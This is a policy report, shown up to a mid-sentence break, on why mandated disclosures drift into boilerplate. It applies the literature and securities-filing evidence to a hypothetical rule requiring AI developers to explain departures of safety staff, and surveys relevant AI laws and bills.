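# Why Mandated Disclosures Become Boilerplate, and What That Predicts for Filings on AI Safety Departures

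## What an exit filing is and which rules it would copy

Governments often regulate companies through mandated disclosure, a legal duty to give specified information to the public, a regulator or a customer. Lenders must state the yearly cost of a loan, drug makers must list side effects, and companies with shares on a US stock exchange must publish an annual account of what could harm them. Supporters expect readers to make better choices when they know more, and companies to behave better when outsiders can see what they do.

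Many of the resulting texts become boilerplate, standard wording that could appear unchanged in the documents of many filers (the companies that must make the disclosure). Readers of boilerplate often learn little more than that the company obeyed the rule. Few scholars dispute that this happens, but they disagree about the cause and the damage. Some hold that mandated disclosure rarely works whatever the wording, and others that filers choose vague words because those are safest. A third group thinks a careful reader can still learn something from standard wording, and a fourth that the outcome depends on how regulators design the rule.

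The dispute now applies to artificial intelligence. AI developers employ safety staff, whose main work is finding, measuring or reducing the dangers of the developer's models. A few have quit and said publicly that the work frightened them. Outsiders would like to know how many others left for the same reason, and one way to find out would be to make the developer explain. In this report, an exit filing is a hypothetical statement that an AI developer would be required to make about why a member of its safety staff left.

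### Specific wording and boilerplate

Here are two invented sentences about one invented departure.

- "Dr. Lena Ortiz, who led our tests of whether models can help build biological weapons, resigned on 3 March after we cut testing of our newest model from six weeks to nine days over her written objection."
- "Dr. Ortiz has left the company to pursue other opportunities, and we thank her for her many contributions to our safety mission."

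Both could be true, since Dr. Ortiz may well have another job lined up. The first is more specific, because it names a person, a task, a date, two durations and an event. Specificity here means how much a text names particular people, places, dates, amounts and events. The second is boilerplate, because any developer could change the name and file it about any leaver (the person or firm whose departure the filer is reporting), including one who moved abroad to be near a sick parent.

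Researchers often measure specificity because it is easy to count, but it is only a rough guide to whether a reader learns anything useful. For example, "Dr. Ortiz, who joined in May 2022 and managed fourteen people in our London office, left on 3 March" is specific but gives no hint of why Dr. Ortiz left.

### Three filing duties that already exist

US securities law has three models for an exit filing, each with a long record of filings. In all three, companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, file documents intended for investors, though anyone can read them for free.

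The risk-factor section is Item 1A of the annual report, and most companies have had to include it since late 2005. In it the company describes, in its own words, what could harm the business. Smaller companies may leave it out. The section also has a use in court, because a 1995 statute gives companies a safe harbor for forecasts that they accompany with meaningful cautions. (A safe harbor is a rule that shields a speaker from liability if stated conditions are met.)

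When a company's outside auditor resigns or is dismissed, the company must report the change within four business days under Item 4.01 of a short report called Form 8-K. The company must disclose certain disagreements with the auditor, and the auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. Investors care about these filings because an auditor sees the company's books before they do.

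Companies report the departures of directors and senior officers on the same form, under Item 5.02, with the same four-day limit. They have to explain a departure mainly when a director leaves over a disagreement with the company. For an officer, they need to report only the fact and date of the departure.

None of the three rules would cover Dr. Ortiz. The two 8-K items apply to auditors, directors and a short list of top executives, and a head of biological-weapons testing is normally none of these. A developer whose securities are not registered with the SEC does not make these filings.

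### The baseline exit filing

A legislature that wanted exit filings would probably start from Form 8-K, which already covers departures. In the simplest version, when a member of the safety staff resigns or is dismissed, the developer publishes a statement within days that names her and gives the reason she left. The developer alone writes the statement, and it can be any length because the rule prescribes no questions, checkboxes or categories. The employee has no right to see it beforehand or to reply in the same filing.

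This baseline exit filing takes its trigger and deadline from Form 8-K and its free-form text from the risk-factor section, and it leaves out the reply letter that goes with an auditor change. A rule could make any of these choices differently, for example by sending the statement to a regulator instead of the public, putting fixed questions to the developer, or letting the person who left respond. The baseline is a useful starting point because it is how a rule to "make them say why" would look if it were drafted without much thought.

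### When a statement is informative

An exit filing is worth having if it helps a reader tell one kind of departure from another. Let $D$ mean that a dispute over how the developer was handling danger from its models helped cause the departure, and let $s$ be the statement the developer files. The likelihood ratio of $s$ is how many times more probable the statement is if that cause was present than if it was not:

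$$\text{LR}(s) = \frac{P(s \mid D)}{P(s \mid \text{not } D)}$$

A ratio of 1 means the statement is equally likely either way, so a sensible reader who sees it should not change her mind. The further the ratio lies from 1, in either direction, the more the statement informs. Take two kinds of statement, with invented percentages:

- "Left to pursue other opportunities", filed after 60% of disputes and 75% of other departures: LR = 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8.
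- "Resigned over shortened testing", filed after 20% of disputes and 0.5% of other departures: LR = 0.20 / 0.005 = 40.

Multiplying the ratio by the reader's prior odds gives her new odds. If she thinks one safety departure in ten involves such a dispute, her prior odds are 1 to 9. After the first statement, her estimate falls from 10% to about 8%. After the second, it rises to about 82%.

An exit rule's success depends on how well its candid statements distinguish disputes from ordinary departures and on how often filers make them, so a high ratio on one kind of statement is not enough. If 100 of 1,000 departures involved disputes, about 25 filings would contain the candid statement, and 20 of those would involve a real dispute. Filings on the other 80 disputes would use wording that barely distinguishes them from hundreds of ordinary departures.

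Real percentages are scarce because outsiders rarely learn the true cause of a departure. Studies of auditors often use a later restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, as a sign that something was wrong when the auditor left. AI safety has no equally clear marker.

### The law as of December 2026

No US rule now in force appears to require AI developers to explain why safety staff left, and the reported terms of the main bills before Congress include no such requirement. This is based on California's full statute, the reporting sections of New York's, and accounts of federal proposals up to late October 2026. It does not cover Illinois' SB 315.

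The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is the fullest of these laws. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with revenues above $500 million. Those larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, as well as risk assessments when they release a model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. A developer may redact its publications to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

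One SB 53 duty does resemble an exit filing. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days, together with "a justification for that modification". The duty covers only changes to the document, so the developer wouldn't have to explain if the employee who wrote the framework resigned in protest. If it chose to explain, SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements might apply, but only if the explanation concerned catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, or whether it follows its framework. "Left to pursue other opportunities" would be hard to fit into any of those categories, and the ban exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

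The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework and model reports similar to California's, but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It also requires each large developer to file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years, or sooner if the information in it materially changes. The statement must list names, addresses, major owners and three contact people. If one of those contacts were a safety manager who quit, the developer might have to refile with a new name, but nothing on the list would require it to say why the manager left.

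The statement must also contain whatever else a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services requires. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the office can also make rules under the act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Of the texts considered here, this is probably the one that could produce an exit filing without a new statute. That would be a stretch, because employees' reasons for leaving have little in common with a list of addresses and owners, and a developer could plausibly argue that the office had exceeded its powers.

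The closest match by name in Congress is the AI Systems Transparency Act, which two Democratic and two Republican senators announced on 24 September 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). According to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*, companies would have to disclose what data their models collect, how they protect children and adults, and what they do to prevent misuse or dangerous operation. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the duty. That list does not include staff departures, and neither do the terms of the House's Frontier Act and AI Kill Switch Act as described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), which concern audits, risk assessments and the ability to shut systems down.

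The bill with the most powerful backers is harder to check because Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had published no text when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described their talks in mid-September. The reported terms were a duty of care for developers, a federal power to block unsafe releases, and an override of state AI laws. If the override survives, it could also apply to a state's exit-filing rule. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described the measure as unlikely to become law.

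A discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn would require employers to report AI-related layoffs and role changes to the Department of Labor every quarter, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to CFO Dive. The reports would cover AI's effects on jobs, so they would not include a researcher who quit over a model's dangers.

Nobody seems to have proposed an exit filing in September 2026, which is a little surprising because a resignation was the news. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reported calls for model testing, audits and oversight after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon left with a public warning. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders, citing "multiple whistleblower accounts", and asked for binding standards and independent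 evaluations. Their letter mentioned whistleblower protection only among further measures that deserve attention. In late October, DiMolfetta's (2026) *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* reported a disclosure framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation, but it covered the part AI plays in building new models.

### A duty to explain and a right to speak

Lawmakers who worry about silenced AI employees have mostly turned to whistleblower protection, which people easily confuse with an exit filing. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes whistleblower laws as barring employers from retaliating against employees who disclose wrongdoing through proper channels. Employees can typically sue or complain to an agency if their employer punishes them.

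An exit filing would require the developer to write something about every safety departure, whether or not the departing employee wanted to talk. Whistleblower law depends on an employee deciding to take a risk, but the resulting account comes from someone with no reason to flatter the company.

The audience differs too. SB 53, a California law, protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This group is close to safety staff, though perhaps narrower. They are protected when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to fix the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that it poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, which the act sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,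 or more than $1 billion in damage. Their reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the attorney general will publish anonymized yearly summaries, so the public would see totals and general descriptions, but no account of why one person left.

Federal proposals would set a lower threshold for protection. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, favour Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act because it covers disclosures of a "substantial and specific" danger even where no one has broken a law. They mainly object that the bills help employees only after they have spoken. A nondisclosure agreement deters an employee who does not know that a court would refuse to enforce it, so they want Congress to copy an SEC rule that makes imposing a silencing agreement an offence in itself.

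That complaint matters for exit filings too. Under the baseline, the leaver is usually the only person outside the company who can tell whether the stated reason is true. If she has signed a promise never to criticise her former employer, as OpenAI pressed departing staff to do until 2024, the developer can file "to pursue other opportunities" and expect her not to contradict it. SB 53 would protect her if she took a qualifying concern to the attorney general, but not if she replied to the filing in public, because its list of protected recipients does not include the press or the public.

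## The view that mandated disclosure rarely works

A developer that can give "to pursue other opportunities" as the reason for a safety researcher's departure, and expect no contradiction, can comply with a disclosure rule without helping anyone. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, law professors at the University of Chicago and the University of Michigan, think most mandated disclosure is similarly unhelpful. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010; published in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review in 2011), they gathered studies of loans, medical consent, online contracts and police warnings, and concluded that failure is inherent in the method. Ben-Shahar wrote in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), a post introducing their book of the same name, that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

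They use "mandated disclosure" more narrowly than usual, to mean rules that make one party give another a standard packet of information so that the second can choose better, as when a lender informs a borrower or a surgeon informs a patient. They exclude securities filings that experts use. An exit filing would also fall mostly outside their definition, because the developer would address it to the public, so applying their argument to one means extending it beyond its intended scope.

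### Why lawmakers keep choosing disclosure

The account starts with what Ben-Shahar and Schneider call trouble stories. A family loses its house or a patient dies, and legislators feel they must act. The pressure is only toward more rules, because people can identify someone a missing rule might have saved but not those burdened by a needless one. A safety researcher's alarming resignation is a trouble story too, vivid but revealing little about how many colleagues left for the same reason.

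Disclosure appeals to legislators because it costs the government almost nothing, leaves prices and products alone, and suits believers in both free markets and personal autonomy. The Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which makes lenders state the cost of credit in a standard way, by 92 votes to 0. When a disclosure fails, legislators seldom abandon the method, since they can always conclude that the form needs more information. A long list of mortgage disclosures did not prevent the subprime crisis, and Congress responded with a law that included another mortgage disclosure.

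Disclosure duties accumulate because each new trouble story adds one and legislators gain little by removing old ones. Legislators also consider disclosures one at a time, while the public receives all of them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider call this the accumulation problem and treat it as their decisive argument. They illustrate it with an invented man, Chris Consumer, who reads every mandated disclosure he receives. He gets through the warning on the toaster cord, the towing company's terms and a 2,023-word pharmacy privacy notice, then falls asleep over his mortgage papers. Any one of these might be worth his time if he had nothing else to do.

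### Why readers get so little from it

Most people don't read disclosures. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite Bakos and colleagues, who found that roughly 1 person in 1,000 scrolls through a website's terms before agreeing to them. Those who did spent a median of 29 seconds on pages averaging more than 2,000 words, enough time to read fewer than 150 of them. The software site PC Pitstop once hid a promise in its license agreement to pay $1,000 to any user who responded. Someone claimed it after four months and 3,000 downloads.

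Reading a disclosure also doesn't ensure that people understand, remember or use it. In one study, 90% of consumers misunderstood how a lender's quoted interest rate relates to the annual percentage rate, the figure central to the 1968 act. Patients remember about a third of the basic facts their doctors give them when asked open questions, and about half when asked multiple-choice questions. Between 78% and 96% of US suspects waive their rights after police read them the Miranda warning about their rights to silence and a lawyer.

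A reader who understands a disclosure may still not want to make the decision. In a study that scored patients from 0 to 100, they averaged 80 on wanting information and 33 on wanting to make their own medical decisions. The reader also lacks the experience with earlier cases that lets an expert see which facts matter, and more facts don't make up for that. Expert racing handicappers predicted races no better with 40 facts than with 5, though they felt more confident.

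The evidence is uneven. Ben-Shahar and Schneider call the PC Pitstop story anecdotal, and they did not run the studies they collected. But the results come from unrelated fields and mostly agree. Ben-Shahar and Schneider admit some exceptions, such as the single-letter hygiene grades that Los Angeles County puts in restaurant windows, which avoid nearly every difficulty on their list. The grades seem to have changed where people eat and led restaurants to clean up.

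### Why filers satisfy the form and miss the purpose

Ben-Shahar and Schneider think many disclosure rules are hard to follow in a useful way, so they do not assume that filers act in bad faith. A doctor must tell patients what a reasonable person would want to know about a drug, and aspirin alone has more than twenty known side effects, from heartburn to life-threatening allergic reactions. After the Federal Reserve issued detailed rules under the lending act, the legal scholar Edward Rubin complained that even its own compliance pamphlets did not meet the requirements.

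A filer that doesn't want to inform people has many ways to avoid it, especially if it chooses the wording. When health plans had to disclose how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might harm care, and more of them described the incentives as rewards for good care. EU law requires drug leaflets to list side effects, but in one study 40% of leaflets didn't indicate how likely any side effect was. One unit of the University of Michigan hospital gives patients the same boilerplate consent statement for all its procedures. Penalties seldom deter these practices because a bad disclosure rarely injures anyone enough to justify a lawsuit.

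Their longest example is the Clery Act, which makes some 6,600 US colleges publish crime statistics. The act was passed after a student was raped and murdered in her dormitory. An expert who audits the colleges said she had never found one that fully complied. The reports give total crimes without rates, so a large college looks worse than a small one. A college that polices its campus well and encourages victims to come forward also looks more dangerous than one that does neither. Exit filings could mislead in the same way, because a developer whose safety staff feel free to object in writing would have more disputes on record than one whose staff keep quiet.

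### The critics and the authors' answer

*Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015) opened The Regulatory Review's seven-part series on the book. Writing in the same publication, the economist Ginger Jin challenged the assumption that disclosure can work only through its readers. After Medicare published ratings of dialysis clinics, patient deaths fell at the badly rated ones, even though the ratings did not change how many patients they had. Large water utilities that had to report contaminants cut violations by 30 to 44%, and the more severe health violations by 40 to 57%, even though customers can hardly switch water supplier. A 1986 requirement to report toxic pollution prompted some large companies to promise cuts of up to 90% before they had filed any reports. Jin also argued that companies game a disclosure only if they expect it to matter.

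This is the best reply in the series because it doesn't depend on whether people read disclosures. The evidence on hospital ratings is disputed, though. Ben-Shahar and Schneider had already argued in 2010 that the favorable studies suffer from selection bias, and they preferred a study that found providers growing reluctant to treat the sickest patients. More important for exit filings, Jin's examples all involve measurements. A utility can report better contaminant figures only by cleaning the water or cheating, but an AI developer can make a resignation sound better by rewording the filing.

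Another contributor to The Regulatory Review listed successes that the book omits, including Energy Star labels, fuel-economy standards and greenhouse-gas reporting. Energy Star is a weak example, since manufacturers choose whether to seek the label. Securities law is a better one, because companies must publish accounts certified by an accountant, and investors and the government can both sue over lies, which probably reduces fraud. The same critic complained that the book mixes up disclosures required by law with terms that companies write to protect themselves, such as the iTunes agreement. The complaint also applies to the article, because the 1-in-1,000 figure and the $1,000 clause both come from private online terms. This probably doesn't matter much for the claim about readers, who are unlikely to check whether the law requires the fine print before they skip it.

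Two critics accepted that people don't read disclosures but rejected the conclusion. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Radin Essay on Ben-Shahar's & Schneider's Book on Disclosure*, the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin pointed out that lawmakers often impose these duties because of what companies do when they can write their own fine print. Without the duties, the same inattentive consumers would face the same companies with less protection. An essay in The Regulatory Review called disclosure "a fig leaf for not regulating" and blamed the failure on laws that let companies bind people to terms they would never expect.

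*Disclosure as Distribution*, a reply to the article, asks by what standard disclosure has failed. People who think doctors owe patients the facts out of respect will consider the duty fulfilled once the doctor states them, whatever the patient does next. People who weigh costs against benefits may accept partial success. The reply also points out the article's concession that disclosure can help unsophisticated readers where others are sophisticated, as in securities markets. In *TMI?*, a review of the book, Bubb wrote that the best design for disclosure was still to be determined, a question that matters to people who would fix the rules instead of repealing them.

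Ben-Shahar and Schneider closed The Regulatory Review's series with *Response to Disclosurites* ("Disclosurites" is their name for people who favor mandated disclosure). They replied that nobody had really disputed its dismal record in consumer, investor and patient protection, and that the successes were few and modest. They said decades of attempts to simplify the forms had "barely budged the meter". They wanted lawmakers to repeal useless disclosures, partly because each one takes readers' attention away from other disclosures. They responded to Jin on food labels, where they think the results are mostly disappointing, but did not address her dialysis and water figures.

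They do not object to reports that a government collects in order to act on them, such as income reports to the tax authority, emissions reports to the Environmental Protection Agency, and banks' reports to the Federal Reserve. An exit filing sent to a regulator with power over the developer would be much like a bank's report. The baseline exit filing goes to everyone and obliges nobody to act, so it is closer to the disclosures they criticize.

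### What changes when the readers are few and motivated

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure works only if lawmakers ask for the right thing, filers supply it, and readers find, understand, remember and use it. A failure at any step defeats the purpose, and a different audience can fix only the steps that depend on readers.

Most of these problems would be smaller for exit filings, because regulators, journalists, investors and job candidates would go looking for them. If the large developers together filed 200 statements a year, each 80 words long, a reporter on the subject could read all 16,000 words in about an hour. The strongest objection to mandated disclosure, that people face too many disclosures to read, therefore has little force in her case. The findings on literacy and on reluctance to decide also have little force for professional readers such as regulators, whose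 job is to decide. Job candidates are more like the patients in the studies, since they rarely choose an employer and may decide on pay alone.

Candidates could rely on what reporters tell them, but Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubted that a few expert readers of consumer disclosures can serve everybody else. They thought experts could get the information without a mandate, and companies can give careful readers a better deal than the rest. Comcast, for example, let customers opt out of compulsory arbitration within 30 days, a right useful only to people who had read the terms. Neither objection fits exit filings well. An outsider can't discover an internal dispute by testing a product, especially when the person who left has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and a developer would publish the same text for everyone.

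Expertise remains a problem even for these readers. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that experts interpret facts by recognizing patterns, which they learn through practice and trial and error. A reporter who has read 300 exit filings seldom finds out why the people left, so she could become an expert on the wording and still know little about the departures.

The problems on the writers' side all remain, and some get worse. A researcher may leave because her employer cut testing, because a rival offered more money, and because she hated the commute. The baseline rule requires "the reason" without specifying which, so a developer can truthfully report the least revealing one. It may not know the others if she gave the personnel department only a polite explanation when she left. The developer also has more cause to be guarded than the health plans did, because a newspaper could lead a story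 with a candid sentence that a patient would have skipped. Fear of liability, which some scholars think is the main cause of vague wording, would make it more guarded still. Attentive readers may catch an outright lie if the researcher talks to them, but a vague sentence contains no specific claim for them to check.

The argument about lawmakers also applies to exit filings. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) told policymakers to "bite the bullet" and work out which social problems need a meaningful regulatory response. An exit-filing rule would let a legislature respond to a frightening resignation without deciding whether to require audits or restrict releases.

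The half of the argument that survives is about writers, and it has less evidence behind it. On this view, readers' limits are the most important reason disclosure fails, and the best numbers are about readers. The evidence on writers consists of the health plans, the drug leaflets, the hospital form and some journalism about college crime reports. All of it points the same way, but none of it involves a company explaining a departure, and the writers were mostly addressing people who weren't paying attention.

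### What this view predicts for the baseline exit filing

If the argument extends to the baseline, it predicts that reporters would read the filings and learn little from them. Each developer would settle on a sentence that suits almost any departure and use it whether the person left over a dispute or because they were moving house, so the likelihood ratio of a typical statement would stay near 1. Developers would probably settle on this wording early. The argument gives no reason to expect a candid period followed by a slow decline, because none of the evidence on writers tracks one filer's wording over several years.

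This view also predicts that lawmakers would respond to a scandal by keeping the rule and requiring more items, which would make the filings longer. Such a scandal might arise if a former employee revealed that a filing's reference to "other opportunities" hid a bitter fight over testing. Meanwhile, a legislator pressed by reporters on AI safety could point to the filings as something already done.

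Jin's reply suggests that the rule might still do some good. A developer that must announce every departure within days has a reason to settle disputes before people resign. The filings would also show how many safety staff left, a number that careful wording can't make look smaller. The developer could lower it only by keeping its people or by moving them into jobs that the rule doesn't cover, and the second would resemble the way rated hospitals grew reluctant to take the sickest patients.

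## The view that vague wording is the safest choice for the filer

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's best evidence is about people who don't read disclosures. Scholars of accounting and securities law have paid more attention to the people who write them, and some think a company has good reason to be vague even if every reader is paying close attention. In their view, a lawyer drafting a filing weighs the risks of a specific sentence against those of a vague one, and the vague one usually looks safer. Securities filings are a good place to test this idea because thousands of companies answer similar questions every year.

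### How annual reports changed

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, measured the text of 75,991 annual reports that 10,452 US companies filed between 1996 and 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. They measured boilerplate by counting the words in sentences that contained a four-word phrase extremely common across all companies that year. They also counted "sticky" words, meaning words in sentences that repeated an eight-word phrase from the same company's previous report. Both counts roughly tripled. Specificity, measured per thousand words, fell almost every year.

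The number of boilerplate words tripled, but reports also more than doubled in length, so the share of boilerplate probably rose by something like 40%. The fall in specificity is harder to explain away. After allowing for each company's size, debts, losses and industry, Dyer and colleagues estimated that reports lost about 0.7 specific items per thousand words each year, from a typical level of about 51. That is a fall of more than a fifth over seventeen years.

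They then used a program to sort the text into 150 topics based on which words tend to occur together. Three topics accounted for nearly all the growth: the valuation of assets (about 4,300 extra words in the median report), internal controls (2,200) and risk factors (2,100). Each grew sharply when a new rule on the subject took effect. No other topic shrank enough to offset this growth, which fits the idea that companies add disclosure and seldom remove it. Companies for which a new rule mattered little often complied with especially generic text.

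These figures mostly show companies keeping old text and adding new subjects in generic wording, rather than making the same passage vaguer each year. One of those subjects, the loss of key staff, is close to this report's. The paragraph that the program picked as most typical of risk factors warns that the company depends on its key staff, that many of them "would be difficult to replace", and that losing any of them could hurt the business. Any company could file that paragraph in any year, whether or not anyone had resigned.

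Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, warned against drawing strong conclusions from any single finding in such a high-level study. Dyer and colleagues also said they had not measured whether the reports became less useful. The trends persisted when they controlled for each company's litigation risk, which casts some doubt on the view that fear of lawsuits drives the change. A steady fear of lawsuits could explain why text stays vague, but not why it becomes vaguer over time.

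### Why a careful lawyer prefers the vague sentence

Suppose Dr. Ortiz, a fictional head of biological-weapons testing, leaves an AI developer, and the developer's lawyer writes that the company cut testing "from six weeks to nine days". If the testing took eleven days, the statement is false. If it took nine, a regulator, or a lawyer for someone the model later harms, could quote the statement as an admission. Writing that Ortiz left "to pursue other opportunities" avoids both problems.

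Vague wording also makes a filer less likely to omit a risk. Cazier and colleagues (2018), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, read more than 500 rulings on companies' requests to dismiss lawsuits over allegedly misleading forecasts. Judges who found a company's warnings inadequate most often said that it had omitted an important risk, while those who found the warnings adequate most often said simply that the company had warned of things that could change its results. For example, a warning about "disruptions at our facilities" covers both a fire and a flood at a company's Ohio plant, while a warning about a fire there omits the flood.

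The 1995 safe harbor for forecasts gives companies a further reason to write broad warnings. If a judge accepts a company's cautions as "meaningful", the claim is typically dismissed before anyone examines what its managers knew. Congress's report on the law said boilerplate would not be enough, but the statute doesn't define "meaningful", so judges have relied on rough signs of it. One supported a ruling for Motorola by noting that its risk factors ran to more than eight pages. Another accepted a company's warnings because they were virtually identical to wording that an appeals court had approved.

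Rulings like that make copying sensible as well as easy. In initial public offerings, where a company first sells shares to the public, lawyers usually start with text from recent offerings, mostly by companies in the same industry, and revise it as they learn about their client, as McClane (2019) explains in *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking*. A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told Cazier and colleagues that his firm keeps a database of risk factors and of the SEC's comment letters, in which SEC staff question a filing, and uses it to estimate how likely a client's text is to draw a letter. A lawyer can check how judges and regulators have responded to a copied sentence, which she can't do for one she has just written.

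Companies copy even more from themselves. Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, compared each company's risk factors with its own from the year before, using sequences of three consecutive words. If $A$ is the set of sequences in one document and $B$ the set in the other, their resemblance is

$$R = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Identical documents score 1. "Dr. Ortiz has left to pursue other opportunities" contains six three-word sequences, and changing the name to Dr. Chen replaces two of them. The two versions share four of eight sequences, so they score 0.5 even though only the name differs. Nelson and Pritchard's median scores from one year to the next were about 0.61 for companies likely to face a securities lawsuit and 0.77 for companies unlikely to face one. Risk factors from two different companies typically scored about 0.01.

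Very few people gain by cutting old text. Nelson and Pritchard found that companies wrote more risk factors when their chance of being sued rose but didn't cut any when it fell. The researchers had expected this because an old warning costs almost nothing to keep. They thought companies would drop one only when it became absurd, such as a warning about the year-2000 computer bug in 2001. In 200 SEC letters that Cazier and colleagues read, staff asked companies to add a risk factor 57 times and to remove one 7 times. McClane suggests that companies may also be reluctant to pay for a fresh, clear template because they can't stop rivals from copying it.

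Together, these habits can explain more of the drift toward broad wording than the fear of lawsuits can alone. A lawyer adds broad wording when a new rule or worry appears, and the next year's lawyer starts from that text.

### What judges and SEC staff do with vague text

Cazier and colleagues also tested whether vague text protects companies in court. They examined 144 lawsuits in which a judge had ruled on a company's warnings, along with 231 related annual reports from 2006 to 2015. They counted the words in each risk-factor section and the share of them that named a person, organization, place, date, time, percentage or sum of money, then compared both figures with those of the company in the most similar business. They controlled for the company's size, share-price swings, industry, year and federal court circuit.

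Judges were less likely to reject warnings that were longer and less specific. A company at the 75th percentile for length had an estimated 7.6% lower chance of an adverse ruling than one at the 25th percentile. The same difference in vagueness lowered the chance by 13.7%. Most of the effect of vagueness seemed to come from leaving out the names of people, organizations and places, and less of it from leaving out numbers. If judges treated exit filings similarly, that would be a problem for a rule meant to get developers to describe a dispute between named people.

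SEC staff questioned the risk factors in 1,607 of 33,725 annual reports. They were slightly less likely to do so when the wording resembled that of other companies in the industry. The equivalent step in the ranking was associated with only about a 0.5% lower chance of a letter. Length made no difference, and vagueness made little or none once the researchers had allowed for how standard the wording was. When staff did write, their most common complaint was that the text wasn't specific enough.

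The court result is more useful here, but it has limits. All 144 companies had already been sued, so it can't show whether vague text prevents lawsuits. Cazier and colleagues said the link might not be causal, since companies that use more boilerplate may also have warnings that are better in unmeasured ways. The safe harbor protects forecasts, and the reason someone resigned is a fact about the past, so a developer couldn't use it to defend an exit filing. Lawyers drafting exit filings would probably still choose words broad enough to cover whatever turns out to have happened.

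### Evidence that vague wording can cost the company

Nelson and Pritchard found that before the SEC made risk factors mandatory in 2005, companies at high risk of being sued wrote more, revised more from year to year and used more readable language than companies at low risk. They followed 181 high-risk and 112 low-risk companies from 1996 to 2010, using facts such as a company's size and falls in its share price to estimate its chance of facing a securities class action, a lawsuit on behalf of many investors at once. The pattern in the voluntary years is the opposite of what we would expect if fear of lawsuits were enough to produce boilerplate.

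Nelson and Pritchard argue that the safe harbor gave these companies a reason to take care, because courts could refuse to protect stale warnings. They cite a 2004 appeals ruling against the drug and medical-device company Baxter, whose cautions had stayed the same while its risks changed. Companies that didn't expect lawsuits had little reason to write anything useful until the SEC made them. Those companies rewrote their risk factors heavily in 2005, but the text soon became as repetitive as before. The two groups ended up revising theirs to about the same extent, although the companies at higher risk of lawsuits still wrote more.

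This contradicts Cazier and colleagues less directly than it seems to. Nelson and Pritchard measured whether a company changed its text, and a lawyer can rewrite a vague paragraph every year without naming anyone. But the finding still counts against a simple version of the liability argument. The threat of a lawsuit made companies write more carefully when they believed judges would punish stale text, so its effect depends on which kinds of text judges actually punish.

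McClane's evidence weighs more heavily against the idea that vagueness is safe. He studied 2,751 initial public offerings between 1996 and 2015 and measured how much of each prospectus, the document that describes the company to investors, its lawyers had copied from earlier deals. An extra 10% of boilerplate was associated with about $65,000 less in legal fees. The same increase in some important sections was associated with a 1.5% to 4% higher chance of a lawsuit alleging fraud in the offering, and with a lower offering price relative to what the market would pay, costing the company as much as $6 million. SEC staff didn't examine the more standard prospectuses any less closely.

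McClane thinks the best explanation for this trade is that companies use boilerplate in place of researching their own business. A company that accepts a lower price for its shares can hide something sensitive or skip some of that research. He used statistical matching to check that the result didn't just reflect differences between companies, but he doesn't claim to have proved the cause.

His example is Wayfair, an online furniture retailer. Its prospectus listed furniture stores, department stores and online marketplaces as competitors but didn't mention Overstock.com, a rival with a similar business. Lawyers had copied language from other recent offerings into half of its risk factors, compared with an average of 32% in his data. When analysts pointed out the omission several months later, the shares fell more than 11% in a day and investors sued. McClane rightly presents this as a cost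 of boilerplate. But the judge dismissed the case in 2016, so a lawyer who cared mainly about losing in court could also see the vague wording as a success.

These results may differ because of who punishes the company. Investors in an offering can respond to a vague document by paying less, and the company notices at once. The judges Cazier and colleagues studied were deciding whether a warning met a legal standard, and they accepted fairly general language. Nobody buys anything based on an exit filing. A job candidate might avoid a developer whose filings all sound evasive, but only if she noticed and cared, and she might find that every other developer's filings sounded the same. So the court evidence is probably a better guide than McClane's to how developers would behave, even though his sample is much larger.

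### A break-even calculation

The lawyer's choice can be put in numbers, all of them invented. Suppose a specific sentence about a departure has a probability $p$ of 5% of leading to a claim that costs the developer $L$, $10 million. A vague sentence has a probability $q$ of 1% of bringing a penalty $F$ of $5 million for failing to explain properly. The expected costs are:

$$pL = 0.05 \times \$10\text{ million} = \$500{,}000$$

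$$qF = 0.01 \times \$5\text{ million} = \$50{,}000$$

The vague sentence is $450,000 cheaper. The developer would do better to be specific only if the chance of a penalty exceeded

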